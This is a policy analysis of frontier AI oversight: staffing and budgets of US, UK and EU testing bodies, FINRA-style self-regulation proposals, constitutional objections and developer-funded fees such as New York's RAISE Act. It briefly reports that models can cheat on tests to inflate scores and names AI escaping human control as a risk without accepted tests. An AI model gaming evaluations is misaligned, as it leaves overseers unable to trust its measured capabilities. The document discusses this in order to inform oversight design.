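The evaluator first needs versions of the model with and without its safeguards. If a model refuses to write an attack, the tester can't tell whether it could have written one. Testing the version with safeguards in place shows how easily someone could get round them. On 5 May the centre signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI under which developers may supply models with their safeguards reduced or removed, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing*. It already had agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic.

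Comparing a model's answers with classified information about weapons requires secure computers and cleared staff. Khan finds that the government lacks usable arrangements for bringing the two together. Spending two weeks setting up a secure system would use up half of the longest possible window.

Staff need to have tests ready before a model arrives. For hacking, they can give the model software with known flaws and count how many it exploits. IFP expects a set of tests to last for many years before it needs major updates. That seems optimistic, because when a model passes every test, staff learn only that the tests have become too easy. Some risks have no accepted test yet. Khan's examples are AI systems that escape human control and AI that speeds up the development of better AI. The executive order avoids this problem by limiting its classified test to hacking.

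The evaluator then has to find out what the model can do at its best. That depends heavily on the scaffolding, the software that gives a model tools, memory and repeated attempts. A model might fail to break into a network when it gets one try, but succeed when it can run code, read error messages and try 50 more times. An evaluator who stops after trying one kind of scaffolding may underestimate the danger, because attackers will have months after release to find better kinds.

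Finally, someone has to interpret the scores. IFP describes evaluators reading hundreds of pages of a model's written reasoning to see whether it solved a problem by brute force, or failed because the question was faulty. Models can also cheat on tests, which inflates their scores, as the centre's research blog has discussed. Even when a score is accurate, it takes a biologist or security specialist, depending on the risk, to judge how much the model would help a real attacker.

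If the centre had 33 people, each working the 1,481 hours a year that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission counts as direct work, they could supply about 4,000 hours in 30 days. That assumes everyone, including managers, dropped all other work. Those 4,000 hours are about a twentieth of the 85,000 implied by the commission's fee cap for a reactor licence. Testing a model is surely a smaller job than reviewing a reactor, but if three developers submitted models in the same month, each would get only about 1,300 hours.

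### A deadline is only as strong as the reviewer

Khan explains why this shortage matters in an analysis of a plan that OpenAI published in June 2026. The plan would require a government evaluation of the most capable models before release. The evaluator could not block a release, and if it missed its deadline, the developer could go ahead without penalty. Khan concludes that the requirement would be only as strong as the evaluator's capacity, and therefore weakest when the evaluator was busiest.

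A late review has the opposite effect at the Food and Drug Administration, where a drug stays off the market until the agency approves it. Khan suggests that a missed deadline for an AI model should trigger a limited extension instead of automatic permission. The draft terms for the next round of drug fees contain a similar option. Matching the evaluator's funding to its workload would also help. The tests use relatively little computing power, so most of the money would go to experts and secure computers.

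Khan's argument also applies to the executive order's 30-day window, after which a participating developer can go ahead under the order whether or not the evaluators have finished. The government can still step in by other means, as it did in June, but without a finished evaluation it could block a safe model or allow a dangerous one. Developers would therefore also benefit from an evaluator with enough staff to finish on time.

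### Britain and the European Union

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) does similar work with far more money. The Associated Press reported that the American centre's $10 million was about an eighth of AISI's budget, and Transformer reported that AISI had almost six times the American centre's funding and more than three times its staff. These comparisons imply an AISI budget of $80 million to $90 million. IFP calculates that the United States would spend $850 million a year on testing AI if it devoted the same share of its government budget to it as the UK does.

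| | CAISSI (United States) | AISI (United Kingdom) | AI Office (European Union) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly funds | About $15 million in fiscal year 2026 | $80–90 million (estimate) | Part of the European Commission's budget |
| Staff | 33–43 (estimate) | More than 100 technical staff, plus others | About 125 in 2025, across all its tasks |
| Pay | Top of the ordinary federal scale: $195,200 in 2025 | Up to about £145,000 in technical job adverts in 2025 | EU staff pay scales |
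| Access to models | Voluntary | Voluntary | Can require access |
| Power to stop a release | None of its own | None | Can restrict or withdraw a model from the EU market |

AISI's top advertised salary was close to the top of the American scale, so pay alone doesn't explain its larger staff. It has recruited from leading AI companies, and its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, used to lead OpenAI's governance team.

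The larger budget seems to have produced more visible results. According to Transformer, OpenAI's safety document for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable both list vulnerabilities that AISI found, but none from the American centre. However, the American centre may have found problems that it or the developers kept confidential. AISI has also published results on Chinese models, finding that the hacking abilities of GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro were similar to those of leading closed models released four to seven months earlier.

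AISI is also close to Britain's political leaders. Leung advises the prime minister on AI, and the interim director came from GCHQ, the communications intelligence agency. These links probably help AISI influence other parts of government. They worry observers less than the American arrangement does, perhaps because Leung's role is public and AISI still publishes its findings.

The EU AI Office has the strongest legal position. It is part of the European Commission, which on 2 August 2026 gained powers to enforce the EU's AI Act against developers of general-purpose models. The Commission can demand documents, require access to a model, including its source code, and test the model itself or appoint experts to do so. It can order a developer to reduce a serious risk or take the model off the EU market. Fines can reach 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

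Under the AI Act, a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model meets, or will meet, the Act's threshold for the most capable systems, but it can release the model without waiting for a test or the Commission's approval. The AI Office's staff also promote the use of AI and handle other parts of the Act, which leaves far fewer than 125 people to examine frontier models. These powers are four months old, so there is little evidence yet of how well the office can use them.

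### What appropriations have bought

Developers don't pay for taxpayer-funded testing, which probably makes them more willing to cooperate. But where access is voluntary, a developer can send a model late, limit what testers may do with it or stop sharing models. Testers who fear losing access have a reason to soften their findings, as Gujarat's auditors did when factories could replace them.

There is no good evidence that the American or British testers have softened their findings to keep access to developers' models. Researchers could check by comparing the testers' findings on closed models with those on open-weight models, which anyone can download without the developer's permission. If testers were consistently gentler about the closed models, after allowing for real differences in safety, fear of losing access would be one plausible explanation.

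Developers may also want a capable tester. OpenAI has asked policymakers to give the American centre more money and support, although under OpenAI's plan the centre could not block a release.

Congress has been slow to provide that money. In June 2026 lawmakers tried to authorise closer to $100 million a year for the centre, but a House rule capped the bill at $20 million. The administration could move money from elsewhere in NIST, whose main research account holds about $1.1 billion. Another bill would create a foundation through which companies and charities could support the centre's work. IFP favours the idea, but a company could stop donating after an unwelcome finding.

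A larger appropriation would not protect the centre from political direction. The White House removed a director and the administration halted publications without cutting the budget. No statute sets out the centre's duties, and Transformer argues that writing them into law would make it harder for a hostile administration to get rid of the centre. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's experience suggests that a statute gives only partial protection. A law would protect the AI centre better if it also required the centre to publish its findings and limited the grounds for dismissing its director.

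## Proposals for a national body to approve frontier AI models

No American law requires a developer to get approval before releasing a frontier model. In 2026 AI executives, the Treasury secretary and several outside experts proposed bodies that could review these models. Most of their proposals started from the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which polices stockbrokers. FINRA is a self-regulatory organization (SRO), an industry-funded private body that writes and enforces rules under a government agency's supervision. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, based his proposal on the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) instead.

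### How FINRA works

FINRA is a non-profit corporation that most firms trading securities for the public have to belong to. It collects more than $1 billion a year in fees from the industry. Its staff are not civil servants, so it can set their pay itself.

*Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026) reports that FINRA's board has 12 public governors and 10 from industry. Public governors can't have a material business relationship with a member firm, while industry governors must have a current or recent association with one.

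The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) supervises FINRA. It reviews FINRA's rules and can cancel, add to or delete from them. A firm can appeal a FINRA penalty to the SEC, and then to a federal court.

*A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026) collects several complaints from critics who say FINRA is too gentle with the firms that fund it. Brad Bennett, FINRA's former head of enforcement, has said that some large brokerages find an occasional fine of several million dollars cheaper than following the rules. The most concrete evidence is that FINRA gained the power to label high-risk firms as "restricted" but labelled none in the first year. SLCG Economic Consulting found at least 13 that it thought deserved the label, based on public records such as client complaints and disciplinary events.

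SLCG advises law firms that handle securities disputes, so it may have an interest in finding misconduct. A regulator can also have good reasons to use a new power slowly. Even if FINRA is lenient, these examples don't show that its funding is the cause. Researchers could compare FINRA's penalties with the SEC's for similar conduct, since brokerages have no seats at the SEC.

### Who would decide, who would test and who would employ the staff

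In June 2026, Amodei called for an aviation-style regulator in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, and Anthropic published a more detailed plan, *Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework*. On 14 July, Google DeepMind chief executive Hassabis proposed in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* a standards body modelled on FINRA. Three days later, Bloomberg (via Claims Journal) reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a similar plan. Later that month, Mark Thomas, who has worked in the White House budget office, published the most detailed design for an AI version of FINRA.

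| Proposal | Who decides on release | Who tests | Who employs the testers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hassabis | The developer at first, later a standards body under federal oversight | The standards body, with federal agencies and national laboratories | The standards body, paid mostly by industry, and the government |
| Bessent's reported plan | An independent body reporting to the SEC | Unclear in July | Unclear in July |
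| Anthropic | The developer, but a federal agency could seek to block or restrict a model | The developer and an independent evaluator | Evaluation organisations, or eventually the government |
| Thomas | An SRO, with appeals to a government agency and the courts | The SRO's examiners | The SRO |

Hassabis would define frontier models by their scores on a regularly updated set of benchmarks. At first, developers would voluntarily submit their models for review up to 30 days before release. Once the review had proved effective, a model would have to pass it before anyone could deploy it in the United States. Hassabis doesn't say who would decide that the review was effective, and the body could not refuse a model until that decision was made. According to Kahn, the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio responded that the plan needs a clear and precise route from voluntary to mandatory review.

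At first, the standards body would write its tests in consultation with the developers. Hassabis wants it to learn to write its own tests and keep them secret, because developers who know a test can tune a model to pass it. He would put independent technical experts and open-source representatives on the body's board, but does not say what share of the seats each group would hold.

Google's white paper, published in June, adopts FINRA's structure under the name "FARO", according to Thomas. It would apply the rules to foreign models too. In the long run, each country would test its own companies' models and recognise other countries' approvals. Thomas complains that the SRO proposals before his did not explain who would check compliance or what would happen if a developer disputed a finding.

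Bessent's plan would let both Wall Street and Silicon Valley help set the standards. Banks fear attacks by hackers using AI, so they would have reason to want demanding tests of models' hacking ability, even where developers preferred easier ones. Banks have less at stake in tests for biological weapons. Thomas doubts the plan mainly because the SEC, though experienced with self-regulatory organizations, lacks the technical expertise and security clearances to evaluate models for such threats.

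Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei compares frontier models to aircraft and wants the government to be able to block or reverse a release. But Anthropic's proposed framework is looser than aircraft certification. It would cover developers that train models with more than 10^25 computing operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion on AI research and development. These developers would have to test for four kinds of catastrophic risk, publish the results, and regularly have an independent evaluator review their risk reports and publish its own assessment.

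The framework has no equivalent of the FAA's type certificate, so an agency would not have to approve each model before its release. In one option, the agency would review the published documents for violations, such as a missing evaluation, an evaluator without enough access, or a finding that a model posed a significant risk of catastrophe. If it found one, it could seek fines, a ban on the developer's next releases or, in extreme cases, limits on models already in use.

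Anthropic also suggests ways to restrain the agency. Congress could require it to go to court for these remedies, and could bar it from acting on its own assessment of risk. Under the second limit, the agency would depend heavily on the evaluators' findings, even if its own staff disagreed. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* describes Amodei as wanting a federal agency that can block releases from the first day, but the framework suggests lawmakers could begin with something lighter.

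In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined legislation that would go further. It would keep risk assessments and outside testing, and add evaluators based inside the companies, limits on using AI to build better AI, and government power to block risky training. The embedded evaluators would have access similar to employees', which could give them the kind of internal information that the FAA lacked about the 737 MAX. However, they may also come to share the assumptions of the engineers they work beside every day.

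### Where the proposals stood in December 2026

Hassabis wanted his standards body running before the end of the year, but Congress has not passed a law to create one. His plan had unusually wide support in the industry. Microsoft's Satya Nadella endorsed it, and OpenAI's Sam Altman and Elon Musk both called it thoughtful. The firms that the body would regulate had just watched the government restrict two rivals' models without published standards, so their praise is not evidence that it would be weak. But Axios also reported critics' fears that complex certification would entrench the largest companies, which is the danger Stigler saw in licensing. Hassabis would exempt models below the frontier, which protects most start-ups until they try to compete at the frontier.

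In July, the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, had Bessent's plan, but President Trump had not yet reviewed it. The White House does not appear to have announced a decision since. In September it issued an accord on "super intelligence" that, according to Amodei, advocates steps similar to using embedded evaluators. Anthropic has voluntarily begun working with embedded evaluators.

Amodei's November outline is a set of principles, not yet a bill. It was received coolly outside Anthropic, according to *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026). Axios reported in December that David Sacks, who advises Trump on technology, had called the outline "regulatory capture". In July, Sacks had seen merit in a FINRA-style body and preferred it to direct government regulation.

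In the House, the main rival to these plans is the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin, both Republicans, proposed on 23 July with Democratic support. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reports that the bill would require independent audits and incident reports. Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation explains that the government would license private organisations to check whether each very large developer has an adequate plan for reducing catastrophic risk. These organisations would therefore assess developers' risk plans rather than approve each model.

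OpenAI backs the bill, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that House committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but that none had reached the House floor by 17 September.

Others want the government to have a larger role. On 16 September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) and other campaign groups wrote to Senate leaders asking that the government, not AI companies, set binding safety standards, with mandatory independent audits (ARI, 2026). In October, Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, released principles that include a federal role in testing, according to Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026). In *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must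 Not Replace a Broader Regulatory Framework*, Steele (2026) accepts a narrow role for self-regulatory organizations but argues that they can't replace public oversight.

### Thomas's design for an AI version of FINRA

Thomas tries to prevent capture through the way the SRO chooses its board and the powers of the agency supervising it. Any firm with a model trained on at least 10^26 operations would have to obey the SRO's rules, but foreign firms would have no vote. The supervising agency would set this threshold, since the members could otherwise set it to suit themselves.

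Independent governors would outnumber industry governors by two or three. The developers would elect the industry governors together, so no firm would have a guaranteed seat once the membership had grown. Thomas also worries that firms with stakes in one another would vote as a bloc. Google, for example, has a stake in Anthropic. The independent majority could outvote such a bloc.

A new independent governor would need majority support from both the sitting independent governors and the industry governors. Thomas wants governors whom the industry respects, but this rule would also let developers block a candidate they expected to be strict, so an independent majority might be less independent than it appears. The supervisor could veto a candidate but could not appoint one whom the industry governors had rejected.

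Engineers seconded from the developers would help the SRO's technical staff draft rules and keep their knowledge up to date. No rule would take effect until the supervising agency approved it. The agency could also demand a rule on a particular subject by a deadline, and write its own if the SRO's response was inadequate. Thomas thinks that without this threat, the SRO would write only the minimum the law required.

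A separate enforcement staff would test developers' models, including those used only internally, and audit everything from the choice of training data to monitoring after release. The people who designed a test alongside seconded engineers would therefore not decide whether a model had passed. Those engineers could still learn what the tests contained and take that knowledge back to their employers, so the SRO would probably have to keep them away from any secret tests.

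Thomas expects members of the self-regulatory organisation (SRO) to support enforcement because each rule costs some developers more than others, so at least one firm will usually want its rivals to face scrutiny. That may be true of a particular rule, but a handful of firms that meet regularly could also learn to overlook one another's violations, and all of them would save money if enforcement were lighter for everyone. Thomas therefore adds a legal duty to enforce, and would let the supervising agency punish developers directly or penalise the SRO for neglecting that duty.

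The supervisor would grow out of CAISSI, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre. Thomas would move its work on unreleased models out of NIST, which doesn't regulate anyone, and leave its standards work there. He doesn't expect the agency to be independent because, he argues, the president can remove the leaders of independent agencies at will after *Trump v. Slaughter*. If so, a law limiting the grounds for dismissing its head would give little protection. Thomas relies instead on the SRO's private board. Its members would serve staggered terms of more than four years, and only the board could remove them.

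All of this needs legislation, but Thomas suggests that the president could start without it by using the Defense Production Act to sponsor a voluntary agreement among developers, who would form an early version of the SRO. This body would write testing guidelines for the government centre to approve, and federal agencies could refuse to buy models from developers that ignored the guidelines.

### Whether an ordinary agency could pay AI engineers

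Thomas accepts that a government regulator could in theory have all the advantages of a self-regulatory organization (SRO). Congress could let it hire outside the federal pay scale, charge the industry, skip the usual rulemaking timetable and put industry experts on its technical committees. He argues that Congress has never given a direct regulator these features, and in particular won't let a civil servant earn roughly $1 million a year, his benchmark for what good AI engineers are paid.

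The narrow claim about $1 million salaries seems right, but the broader claim is weaker because Congress has already granted some of these advantages to existing agencies. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, for instance, sets its own pay scale and covers its costs by charging banks. Congress also gave the Nuclear Regulatory Commission extra hiring and pay powers in 2024. An AI agency with similar powers could pay more than the ordinary federal scale allows, even if its salaries stayed far below $1 million.

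A national approval body may not have to match industry pay to hire good people, since CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute have both attracted strong technical staff on government salaries. Some experts will evidently accept lower pay in exchange for public work and early access to important models. But both bodies are small, and a regulator that needed several hundred engineers might not find enough such people.

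The government can also buy expertise without hiring civil servants. Private contractors run most of the national laboratories, and their scientists are not on the federal pay scale. Hassabis's plan already relies on these laboratories for tests that affect national security.

A self-regulatory organisation (SRO) would not remove the need for government experts. Thomas wants the supervising agency to approve the SRO's rules, hear appeals and step in when enforcement fails. To do that well, its staff would have to recognise a weak test or a mistaken finding. If Thomas is right that the government can't hire people with these skills, the agency would depend on the SRO for knowledge, as the FAA did on Boeing. His plan to build the agency around CAISI's existing testers would partly address this problem, but CAISI has few testers.

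Higher pay in the SRO could even make this harder, because the SRO would compete with the supervisor for the same engineers. Higher pay is therefore a good reason to let some evaluators work outside the civil service, but not a reason to let a private board write the rules.

### Keeping industry money away from the standards

*The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* (Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, 2026) offers a different way to limit capture. Nguyen is a former chief AI officer of the National Security Agency, Tabassi is a former chief AI adviser at NIST, and Duffy is a technology policy specialist at the Council on Foreign Relations. They doubt that an independent majority on the board is enough, because members' interests can shift over time.

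They would separate three functions and fund them differently:

- Specifications define what "safe" and "tested" mean. No money from AI companies would pay for this work.
- Infrastructure is the shared software and equipment for running tests. AI companies would pay for it, perhaps through MLCommons, an engineering body that develops benchmarks.
- Evaluation is the testing of a particular model. Public-interest institutions would do this, for example RAND for national security and the Center for Democracy & Technology for civil rights.

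Separating the testing software from the specifications has practical advantages. If every evaluator uses the same tools, a difference between two results is more likely to reflect a difference between the models. It is also easier to accept industry engineers maintaining the software than deciding what counts as a pass. But software that makes some tests easier to run than others will influence which ones evaluators run, so the groups writing the specifications would need some control over the tools.

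Nguyen and colleagues compare industry funding of an evaluator to bond issuers paying for their own credit ratings. Unlike a bond issuer, which can choose another rating agency, a developer under Thomas's plan could not switch evaluators, so its influence would come mainly through the board and the seconded staff. If Congress applied the separation of functions strictly, it would still reduce that influence by keeping the developers' people, as well as their money, away from the standards.

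The comparison raises more doubts about plans with competing private evaluators. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball (2025) proposes that the government authorise several private bodies to certify developers. Certification would be voluntary and would protect a developer from lawsuits over harm caused by its customers' misuse of a model. Ball wants the bodies to compete on cost and technical standards so that better methods can emerge. He includes safeguards against a race to the bottom, but a developer would still have a reason to look for the most lenient certifier.

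Anthropic's framework acknowledges this risk, which it calls "evaluator shopping". It suggests that the government rate evaluators and assign the best ones to developers at random, particularly in high-stakes cases. It also suggests paying evaluators from a common industry fund. Those steps resemble the Gujarat audit reforms, but the framework presents them as options and doesn't include backchecks on the evaluators' results.

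Nguyen and colleagues also want to tie funding to access. A developer would sign a multi-year agreement to provide both money and access to its models, including those it uses only internally, so that it couldn't quietly withdraw either after a bad result. They point out that developers now grant access one release at a time, under non-disclosure agreements. A contract would make evaluators more secure, but a law would be more reliable because a developer could refuse to renew the contract.

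The proposals don't identify a source for the neutral funds for specifications. They are also vague about who would pay the evaluators, although evaluation is the function where leniency would most directly help a particular developer.

A body with early access to every frontier model would be a prime target for spies, so they also propose setting rules for handling secret findings before the first test. They would certify a developer's processes and continuous monitoring, because a certificate for one version of a model soon goes out of date. This approach fits the FRONTIER Act's focus on the developer's risk plan, but it makes the evaluators' work harder to check, since repeating a test is easier than repeating a judgement about a company's habits.

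### The constitutional objection

*One Problem with a FINRA-Like Regulator for Frontier AI* (Morgan, 2026) argues that FINRA itself may be unconstitutional. Morgan is a lawyer at the Washington Legal Foundation, which made the argument in a brief in *Kielczewski v. SEC*. Under the Constitution's Appointments Clause, the Senate must confirm senior officials who exercise significant executive power, and Congress decides whether the president may appoint junior ones without Senate confirmation. FINRA's officials examine firms, write rules and enforce federal law, but they were not appointed in this way.

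An AI body that could keep a model off the market would exercise similar power. Thomas's design may be especially vulnerable, because the protection Thomas values most is a board meant to be beyond the president's reach. Morgan holds that the Constitution requires the president to be able to remove people who carry out federal law. Morgan's article describes a litigant's argument, not a court's ruling, and FINRA still operates.

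A related objection is that Congress can't give government power to a private body that acts without public control. Thomas designed his supervisor partly to meet this objection. The government would approve every rule, could enforce the law itself and would hear appeals. These powers answer the objection, but they don't change how the body's officials are chosen.

It is uncertain how much control courts will require. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, points to *Alpine Securities v. FINRA*, in which a federal appeals court found in a preliminary ruling that FINRA probably couldn't expel a firm through a fast-track process before the SEC had reviewed the case. If courts treated a ban on a new model the same way, the supervising agency would have to review the technical evidence quickly, or the ban would come too late.

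Cato also doubts that an AI SRO would keep the speed that makes it attractive. In the 1930s, SEC chairman William O. Douglas expected stock exchanges to take the lead while the government kept its "shotgun" behind the door. After self-regulation fell short, Congress expanded the SEC's powers in 1975 and put more of the private bodies' rules and penalties under federal review. Tight supervision brings back the approvals and delays that self-regulation was supposed to avoid, but loosening it leaves a private body with too much power.

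Hassabis wants to update the tests perhaps every quarter. If each update counted as a new rule that needed government approval, the body could easily fall behind the models. Cato proposes letting technical standards change continuously and saving the full procedure for decisions with serious consequences, such as blocking a release. Congress could set deadlines for those decisions and specify whether a developer may release the model with temporary safeguards while it appeals.

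Cato would also replace the single SRO with several specialised private bodies. One for hacking risks might answer to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, and another for biological risks to the Department of Health and Human Services. The private bodies would develop tests and carry out audits, but only a federal agency could impose a penalty or make the final decision to exclude a developer from the market. CAISSI would decide which models counted as frontier models and set minimum standards for all the private bodies.

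Keeping coercive decisions in government is probably the best available response to the constitutional objections. Dividing the testing among several bodies is harder to justify while experts are scarce. A general-purpose model might need reviews from more than one body, each with its own staff and secure computers. Cato recognises that developers could look for the most lenient body, and suggests that the bodies audit one another and publish measures of their performance. It is also unclear who would be responsible under the plan for the risk that an AI system escapes human control, because no existing agency regulates that risk.

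## Charging AI developers for their own oversight, with a worked budget

On 1 January 2027 New York will start charging AI developers for their own oversight. The state's amended Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, set out in the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, charges developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and whose revenue, including that of affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous year. To develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state, each must file a disclosure statement and pay a share of the running costs of a new office in the Department of Financial Services, which also regulates banks and insurers.

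This resembles a licence, except that the office does not test or approve models and cannot refuse a licence on safety grounds. The disclosure statement covers the developer's names, addresses, owners and contacts. Developers must also report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, and every three months they send the office a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models they use internally.

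The bill that New York's legislature passed in 2025 would have barred a developer from releasing a model it judged to pose an unreasonable risk of critical harm. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) reports that the governor's amendments removed this ban. The final version also added the charge on developers, which was not in earlier versions or in California's similar law. New York therefore has a funding method that would suit a licensing agency, but it has no licensing requirement.

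### How New York might divide the bill

The Act requires the department to charge large developers "pro rata shares" of all the direct and indirect costs of administering it. It doesn't define what the shares are proportional to, so they could be based on revenue or computing power, or split equally. The new office can make rules to settle this.

The department's charges for cryptocurrency firms are a useful precedent. According to CryptoSlate's *Crypto Law Profile*, each firm's yearly bill has two components, one for supervision and one for the baseline cost of examinations. The department sorts firms into small, medium and large by the value they hold for customers and the number of transactions they handle. It sends four estimated quarterly bills and then a final one that corrects the total. Blockworks' *NY Wants Crypto Startups To Pay 5 Times Per Year for BitLicense* compared the proposal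 for these charges with what banks and insurers already paid.

New York calls the new office DIGIT, short for Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust. The New York State Senate's *SFY 2026-27 Adopted Budget Report* lists $10.4 million for the office for the year that began in April 2026, less than half of the $21.2 million the governor requested. If six developers split the $10.4 million equally, each would owe about $1.7 million, or 0.35 percent of revenue for a company just above the $500 million threshold. The actual charge should be lower, because developers owe only the cost of administering the RAISE Act and DIGIT has other work. In February the department's acting head described it to lawmakers as a central body for digital safety and technological governance (Asrow (2026), in *Joint Legislative Public Hearing on FY 2027 Executive Budget*).

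At IFP's figure of $350,000 per technical employee, $10.4 million would pay for about 30 people if DIGIT spent it on nothing else. Spangler (2026) reported on 21 September, in *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, that DIGIT's first full-time employee, a deputy director, is a technology lawyer who used to run compliance at an AI security company. By mid-November, DIGIT had opened registration and the attorney general had announced a separate unit to enforce the Act, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

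DIGIT needed staff before any developer owed it money, so appropriations had to come first. Lawmakers halved the governor's request even though the state could later recover some of the money from developers.

A developer that doesn't file faces a penalty of $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, which could be less than its share of the costs. But the office can also recover unpaid shares, and the attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A lawsuit is probably a bigger danger to the office's income than developers failing to file. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) identifies the Act as a likely target of President Trump's order directing federal agencies to challenge state AI laws. If a court struck down the whole Act, the office would lose both its powers and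 its fees.

### Europe's fee on large online platforms

The European Union already has several years' experience of charging a small group of technology companies. Under the Digital Services Act, the European Commission supervises online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Each year it estimates what this supervision costs and divides the total among the companies in proportion to their users, up to a cap:

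fee = total cost × (the service's EU users ÷ EU users of all the supervised services)

cap = 0.05% × the provider's worldwide net income in the previous financial year

A provider that made a loss pays nothing, however many users it has, and the others cover its share. Meta complained that this left some companies paying a disproportionate amount.

On 10 September 2025 the EU's General Court annulled the Commission's decisions setting the first fees for TikTok and for Meta's Facebook and Instagram. The Commission had put its method for counting users in decisions addressed to the companies. The court held that the method was an essential part of the fee, so it belonged in a delegated act, a general rule that the European Parliament and the member states can block. The court left the fees in effect for a limited period while the Commission corrected the procedure. The Commission responded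 that the court had found no fault with the principle or amount of the fee. The Commission also said it would adopt a delegated act and then issue new decisions.

New York's courts apply different law, but DIGIT would still be wise to set its formula in a published rule before it sends any bills. With so few payers, each has a lot to gain from challenging the formula.

The European cap would work badly for AI. To raise $100 million a year under it, an agency would need payers with a combined net income of at least $200 billion. The agency would also collect nothing from a developer that spends all its income on larger models, even though that developer might need the most supervision.

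### Four ways to charge

| Basis | Who pays | How steady the income is | How a firm could avoid it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hourly service fees | Developers with a model under review | Varies with the number of submissions | Submit fewer models, or call a new model an update |
| Equal annual fees | Every developer above a threshold | Steady until a developer joins or leaves | Stay just below the threshold |
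| Shares of revenue | Mainly the largest developers | Steady in total if the agency recalculates the shares each year | Book AI sales as part of another product |
| Levy on computing providers | Cloud companies, and their customers through higher prices | Follows spending on computing | Use machines abroad, or its own if the law covers only rented ones |

Hourly fees reward developers that submit well-documented models, but they would leave the agency short of money in years with few models to review and give it an incentive to prolong reviews.

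Equal fees are easy to calculate and hard to dispute, but they can shut out smaller rivals. A $25 million fee would take 5 percent of the revenue of a developer that earned $500 million, but a negligible share of Google's. Stigler would have expected the largest firms to support equal fees because they burden smaller competitors more.

Sharing costs by revenue avoids this problem, but the law then has to define revenue. If the law counts everything a company and its affiliates earn, as New York's $500 million threshold does, Google would pay a very large share because of its advertising, even if its models needed no more testing than anyone else's. If the law counts only AI revenue, a company that adds AI to its office software at no extra charge can report very little.

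Thomas's plan for an AI version of FINRA would charge computing providers instead. The providers would pass the cost on to everyone who uses their machines, including companies that run foreign or open-weight models in American data centres. No single developer would then have much financial leverage over the regulator. The law would set a minimum and maximum levy, as a percentage of spending on computing, to keep the regulator funded and limit its growth.

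Those limits would rise and fall with the size of the industry, which may have little to do with the regulator's workload. Suppose spending on computing is $100 billion a year and the levy has to be between 0.1 and 0.2 percent. The regulator would get $100 million to $200 million. If spending tripled, the minimum would rise to $300 million, even if the same six developers submitted the same number of models. A minimum in dollars, adjusted for inflation, would protect the regulator without giving it money it didn't need.

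The levy would also dilute developers' influence less than it seems to. Google and Microsoft both rent out computing power and develop models, so some of the largest payers would still be firms under review. The law would have to apply the levy to computing that these companies use themselves, or a developer that rented its machines would bear the levy while a rival with its own data centres escaped it.

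### What an AI licensing agency might cost

*A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security*, from the Federation of American Scientists, proposes a much larger version of the government's AI testing centre, with 80 to 150 technical staff. It estimates that the centre would cost $155 million to $275 million to set up and $67 million to $155 million a year to run. The centre would also advise the president in emergencies and fund research, but not issue licences. IFP estimates that a fully equipped centre would cost $84 million a year and a limited one $26 million.

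These estimates are based on government pay, perhaps with special scales and bonuses. The table shows the cost of an agency with 100 evaluators, both on the ordinary federal scale and at Thomas's benchmark of $1 million each.

| Yearly cost, $ million | Ordinary federal pay ($195,200) | $1 million each |
|---|---|---|
| Pay of 100 evaluators | 19.5 | 100.0 |
| Their benefits, offices and other overheads | 15.5 | 15.5 |
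| 40 lawyers, managers and support staff | 14.0 | 14.0 |
| Contractors, at 10% of the lines above | 4.9 | 13.0 |
| Computing | 13.5 | 13.5 |
| Total | 67.4 | 156.0 |

The overheads are the gap between the federal salary and IFP's full cost of $350,000 per employee. They are probably too low in the second column, since some benefits rise with pay. The 40 other staff fit the proportions in the Federation of American Scientists memo and cost $350,000 each. The memo suggests that 128 to 512 advanced processors would be enough for testing. The table assumes 512, running all year at an illustrative $3 an hour:

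512 processors × 8,760 hours × $3 ≈ $13.5 million

The totals fall almost exactly at the two ends of the Federation's range, though this is partly luck, because its range also covers different numbers of staff. About $155 million would be enough for 100 evaluators on industry-level pay, while $67 million would pay for the same number only on the federal scale. The choice of salary changes the total by $89 million, whereas doubling the cost of computing would add only $13.5 million.

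A licensing agency would have some costs that the Federation's centre would not, such as hearings, appeals and inspections of developers' premises. It could save money by leaving basic research to others.

Set-up is a separate cost, and much of it would presumably go on a computing site secure enough to keep foreign governments from stealing a developer's model. Work on the site has to start long before the first application. If six developers had to pay the upper estimate of $275 million in the agency's first year, each would owe another $46 million. It would be better for taxpayers to cover this cost, as they do for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's preparations for advanced reactors.

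### Dividing $155 million among six developers

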